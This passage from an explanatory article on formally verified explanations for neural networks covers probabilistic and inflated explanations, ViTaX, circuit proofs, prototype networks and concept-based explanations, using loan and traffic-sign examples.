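With δ at 0.95, seven answers are enough instead of 11, although there are still 116,280 ways to choose them.

But in the worst case, the weaker guarantee makes the best set harder to find. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, deciding whether any set of at most k features reaches δ is NP^PP-complete for yes-or-no classifiers written as logic circuits. NP^PP contains questions of the form "is there a choice for which most outcomes are favourable?" It includes all of Σ₂ᴾ, the class for finding a minimum explanation that must hold with certainty. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) concludes that exact computation is unlikely to be practical. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues note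 that the hardness extends to neural networks. Even for a decision tree, finding a minimal probabilistic explanation is NP-hard, whereas finding an ordinary minimal explanation takes only polynomial time.

One reason is that fixing an extra feature can lower the probability. In the loan example, the refused applicant has a missed payment and a permanent job. If all four kinds of applicant are equally likely, the network refuses 75% of them with nothing fixed, but only 50% with the job fixed at "yes". With δ at 0.7, the deletion algorithm can therefore return an explanation that contains an unnecessary feature. If it tries to free the missed payment first, the probability drops to 50%, so it keeps the missed payment fixed. It then frees the job and returns the missed payment as the explanation, although the empty set also meets the threshold.

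Checking a single proposed set is much easier. About 26,500 random inputs are enough to estimate its probability to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, however large the network is. Anchors uses sampling in this way, with a target of 95%.

The result also depends on the assumed distribution. Marques-Silva assumes that features are independent and that all their values are equally likely, as in the coin flips above. If applicants instead say "yes" to each question only 30% of the time, the same seven answers give 64% instead of 97%, and it takes ten answers to reach 95%. If the 21 questions are really three questions, each asked in seven wordings, seven answers to the same question give 75%, while two answers to different questions give 100%.

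A bank could use its past applications as the distribution, which would capture such patterns. But if each answer were an independent coin flip, only about 78 of 10,000 past applicants would have answered "yes" to any given seven questions, so an estimate based on them would be rough. Bassan and colleagues prove that with a fixed set of records, a minimal *global* explanation can be found in polynomial time for any model. Such an explanation lists features that preserve the prediction with high probability on average over all inputs. Finding a minimal explanation for a single decision remains NP-hard.

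A developer can conclude from a 97% explanation that the listed answers usually determine the decision, if the distribution is realistic, but the bank can't conclude that they do so for everyone who gives them. Someone with the same seven "yes" answers and 14 "no" answers would be refused, and could reasonably ask why the reason given for another person's approval didn't apply to them. Probabilistic explanations are therefore better for debugging a model or describing it in general than for justifying a decision that somebody may challenge.

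### Replacing single values with ranges

An inflated explanation keeps the full guarantee but allows each listed feature a set of values instead of one. Marques-Silva gives an example in which x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and x₃ is 0, 1 or 2. The model outputs 0 when x₁ is 0 and x₃ is 0 or 2, and some other number in all other cases. For the input (0, 1, 0), the ordinary explanation is

IF x₁ = 0 AND x₃ = 0 THEN the output is 0

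The inflated explanation is

IF x₁ = 0 AND x₃ is 0 or 2 THEN the output is 0

(Marques-Silva's printed rules give the output as ½, but the model description gives 0.) The ordinary rule covers two of the 12 possible inputs, and the inflated rule covers four.

Ranges are more useful for numerical features. The three-input network used earlier assigns its class when

2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + x₃ − 0.5

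is above 0. At the input (1, 1, 1), the explanation "x₃ = 1" inflates to "x₃ is above 0.5", which tells a reader how far x₃ could fall without any risk to the decision.

The program can inflate the other explanation, "x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1", in several ways, because the guarantee holds only if x₁ + x₂ is above 1.25. The ranges could allow anything above 0.625 for both features, or anything above 0.25 for x₁ while x₂ stays at 1. As with the deletion algorithm, the result depends on which feature the program tries to widen first.

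Marques-Silva reports that inflating an explanation doesn't change the complexity of computing it. But inflation doesn't shorten the list, and it doesn't help with the 21 yes-or-no questions, because allowing both "yes" and "no" would leave the answer unconstrained.

Inflated explanations suit contested decisions well. A bank could tell a refused applicant that it refuses everyone with an income below 20,000 and a debt above 5,000, and anyone could test that statement against other cases. This works only if the verifier covered the whole input space, not just the inputs within a perturbation radius.

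### Guarding against one particular mistake

An ordinary verified explanation of a stop sign has to rule out every other sign, but a safety engineer may care much more about one mistake than the others, such as reading "stop" as "60 km/h". *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) introduces ViTaX, which lets the user choose the class to guard against.

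ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly each one affects the score of that target class. It then uses binary search to find the longest run of pixels from the top of the ranking that can all change by up to ε without the target class overtaking the original one. This takes about ten queries for a 784-pixel digit. All the other pixels keep their values, whereas a sufficient explanation fixes the chosen pixels.

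For a "straight ahead" sign with "turn right" as the target, ViTaX highlighted the side of the arrow's shaft where the other arrowhead would be. Wang and colleagues compared it with VeriX on 100 correctly classified images from each dataset:

| | Digits, ViTaX | Digits, VeriX | Traffic signs, ViTaX | Traffic signs, VeriX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the set | 121 | 472 | 31 | 765 |
| Seconds per explanation | 12 | 700 | 47 | 1,536 |
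| Shift towards the target class | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Trials with no switch to the target | 97% | 99% | 70% | 93% |

The third row shows how much the worst permitted change to the chosen features favours the target class. Wang and colleagues call this fidelity, although it doesn't measure agreement between an explanation and the network. ViTaX has an advantage here because it selects features for their effect on the target, which VeriX doesn't try to do. For the last row, Wang and colleagues kept the chosen features fixed and replaced the rest with parts of images from the target class. On traffic signs, the prediction switched to the target in 30% of trials, so the ViTaX sets often aren't sufficient explanations.

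Wang and colleagues count smaller feature sets as better, but a smaller set means that ViTaX could prove less. On a small digit network, replacing an exact verifier with a looser one reduced the average set from 130 features to 111 because the looser verifier certified fewer changes.

ViTaX also ran on five more complex digit networks with up to 694,000 parameters, taking less than 70 seconds per image. For those it used a probabilistic backend, CP-Star, so these results are less certain than those in the table.

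A ViTaX result guarantees that changes of up to ε in the highlighted pixels won't make the network prefer "60 km/h" to "stop". The network could still switch to a third sign, and the guarantee doesn't cover a sticker on other pixels. ViTaX is useful for a safety case built around a list of dangerous confusions, but it wouldn't tell a refused applicant which facts led to the refusal.

### Proofs about image regions

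A feature in a sufficient explanation can be a block of pixels instead of a single pixel. If a digit image is divided into 49 blocks of 16 pixels, the deletion algorithm can free or fix whole blocks, which takes 49 queries instead of 784. The guarantee stays the same, because every pixel in the free blocks can still vary separately within the radius. But if one pixel in a block is necessary, the other 15 stay in the explanation too, so the explanation is minimal only in terms of blocks.

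*Beyond L₂* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that groups pixels into superpixels, which are regions of similar neighbouring pixels. The resulting explanations contain more pixels but are easier to interpret. Grouping also reduces the number of solver queries, but these still take a lot of computation, so large networks remain hard to verify.

Other methods also use regions but prove nothing about them, and their terminology can be confusing. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) calls a set of superpixels a "minimal sufficient explanation" if a ResNet50 network still gives at least 90% of its original score when everything else is blurred. This tests one altered image per set, whereas a verifier covers every image within the radius. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) also selects superpixels, but uses a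 calibration step instead of a proof. Such calibration can support a claim about how often explanations hold across similar images, but not about whether the explanation for a particular image holds.

When somebody must defend a decision, a proved set of regions is as strong as a proved set of pixels and easier to point to. But it doesn't show what the network detected in those regions. A highlighted region over a traffic sign might matter because of the sign's colour, its shape or a smudge on it.

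### Proofs about circuits inside the network

A developer may want to know which parts of a network produce a result, rather than which inputs matter. A part of the network that might account for its behaviour is called a candidate circuit. Researchers usually test one by running the network on sample inputs with the other components set to zero or to their average values.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a proof instead of samples. They start with the whole network and remove one component at a time, leaving it out only if the scores provably stay within a set tolerance of the original network's for every input within a set radius. Verifiers normally examine one network, so Hadad and colleagues join the original and the reduced copy into a single network with a shared input and verify the difference between their outputs.

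They compared this with the same search based on sampling, using individual units as components for digits and convolutional filters for the other datasets:

| Images | Circuit size, sampling | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Circuit size, proved | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
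| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Taxiway (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Most of the circuits found by sampling failed somewhere in the region, but the proved ones were only about one to three components larger on average. The sampling searches took less than a second.

Setting the removed components to zero is questionable, because those values might never occur together in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore also let the removed components take any values they could have for inputs in the region. For digits, the circuits proved under this stricter condition averaged 17 units. Circuits found by setting components to zero averaged 20 units, and only 58% of them met the stricter condition.

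Removing components one at a time doesn't always give a minimal circuit. In a simplified version of the paper's example, three components output x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the network computes whether an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the result is always x₂. Removing either copy alone changes the result, but removing both leaves it correct. A search that tries only single removals would keep all three components when one is enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen under certain conditions, including that the circuit must withstand changes to both the input and the removed components.

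A developer can conclude from a proved circuit that the remaining components reproduce the network's scores on the covered inputs to within the tolerance. This could support a technical audit. But the components are numbered filters and units with no stated meaning, so the result is of little use to an applicant or a judge.

### Proofs about prototypes

Some networks come with units that people can look at. A prototype network compares patches of an image with stored patches from its training images, called prototypes, and each class score is a weighted sum of the similarities. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, show with a made-up penguin classifier how the usual explanations from such networks can mislead:

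| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor penguin | Weight for royal penguin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The scores are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. Such networks usually report the most similar prototypes, and the top one here is the royal's beak. But another image could have the same similarity of 8 to the royal's beak, and similarities of 6 and 7 to the emperor's beak and neck patch. It would score 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the same explanation would fit the opposite decision.

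Adding the neck patch to the explanation fixes this. If the patch has a similarity of 3 and no unlisted prototype has a higher one, then in the worst case emperor scores 81 and royal scores 95. The explanation "strong royal beak, weak emperor neck patch, and nothing else stronger than that patch" therefore guarantees the prediction. The patch is included because it counts against royal and its similarity is low.

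This guarantee covers every image with those similarities, so it has no perturbation radius. It also needs no verifier. When similarity depends on distance, Soria and colleagues can use the triangle inequality to tighten the bounds. If a patch is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, the patch must be at a distance between 4 and 6 from the second. *Beyond L₂* extends the method to networks that measure similarity by angle or treat prototypes as probability distributions.

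But Soria and colleagues added the names in the table to make the example easy to follow, and training neither uses nor produces them. A user can therefore conclude that these similarities guarantee the prediction "royal penguin", but not that the network recognises beaks. The method also works only for networks built around prototypes, so a bank couldn't use it to explain decisions by an existing network of another kind.

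### Explanations made of concepts

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* applies the definitions of sufficient and contrastive explanations to concepts in ordinary image networks. It represents each concept as a direction in the network's internal values. It finds these directions without labelled images by using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns captions about a concept into a list of numbers, and a fitted linear map connects CLIP's numbers to those of the network.

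Erasing a concept removes its direction from the network's internal values. If an image's values are (3, 4) and "water" is the direction (1, 0), erasing "water" leaves (0, 4). A set of concepts is a sufficient explanation if the prediction stays the same no matter which of the other concepts are erased.

With a vocabulary of 300 concepts, a two-concept explanation leaves 2²⁹⁸ combinations to check. The paper avoids checking them all by assuming that restoring an erased concept never turns the network away from its original prediction. Under that assumption, it is enough to erase all 298 other concepts at once and run the rest of the network. The paper supports the assumption with experiments but doesn't prove it for the networks tested, so these explanations have a weaker guarantee than verified ones. However, the method needs only ordinary runs of the network, and it worked on ResNet18,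 VGG19 and CLIP itself.

A single image often had hundreds of explanations, and for one type of VGG19 error the average was more than 10,000. But many explanations recurred across images, so for most of the behaviours tested, such as correctly recognising deer, ten or fewer were enough to cover every image. Explanations with one or two concepts tended to apply most widely, and they are far easier to read than hundreds of pixels.

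Some of the concepts were strange. For satellite images of annual crops that CLIP classified correctly, the most widely applicable explanations included "fairy" alone and "coal" alone. One explanation for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea".

The paper treats irrelevant concepts as a way to detect spurious reasoning, and "sea" may well be a case where the network relies on the background. The direction labeled "sausage" could instead be mislabeled and respond to long, rounded shapes. VGG19's explanations had the most irrelevant concepts, and the paper suggests that the linear maps may similarly be at fault there. The results also depend on the erasure method. One method often changed VGG19's prediction before it had erased anything, so the paper left it out for that network.

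A developer can use these explanations to decide what to test, such as whether the network still recognises ships on dry land. They aren't ready to justify a decision about a person, because the assumption behind the guarantee and the names of the concepts both need checking first.

### Proving the rule and testing the names

Hybrid models are a better starting point because developers can train their concepts on labels. The small second part of a concept bottleneck model is also far easier to verify than a whole image network, and if that part is a written rule, a person can often do the proof by hand. For example, if the rule is that a car stops for a red light or a pedestrian, "red light" alone is a sufficient explanation for stopping.

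The proof takes the network's report of a red light as given. If the network has learned a reasoning shortcut and reports a red light whenever it detects a pedestrian, the explanation is false even though every step of the proof is correct. Errors also add up across concepts. If an explanation lists three concepts that are each right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all three are right only about 86% of the time.

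A verifier can extend the proof a little way back towards the image by showing that the network still reports "red light" after any change of up to ε to the pixels. This would prove that the report is stable, but not that it is correct. Proving correctness would require a formula that defines a red light in terms of pixels, and if such a formula existed there would be little need for a network. The evidence that a concept is named correctly therefore has to come from labelled examples.

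When a bank must defend a decision, the most useful combination is a proved rule over named concepts, published with the measured accuracy of each concept on cases like the applicant's. The proof doesn't show that what the network detects matches each concept's name, but the applicant can help check this. For example, someone refused because the network detected a "missed payment" in a scanned statement can use the statement to show that the payment was made, which they couldn't do if the explanation were a list of pixels.
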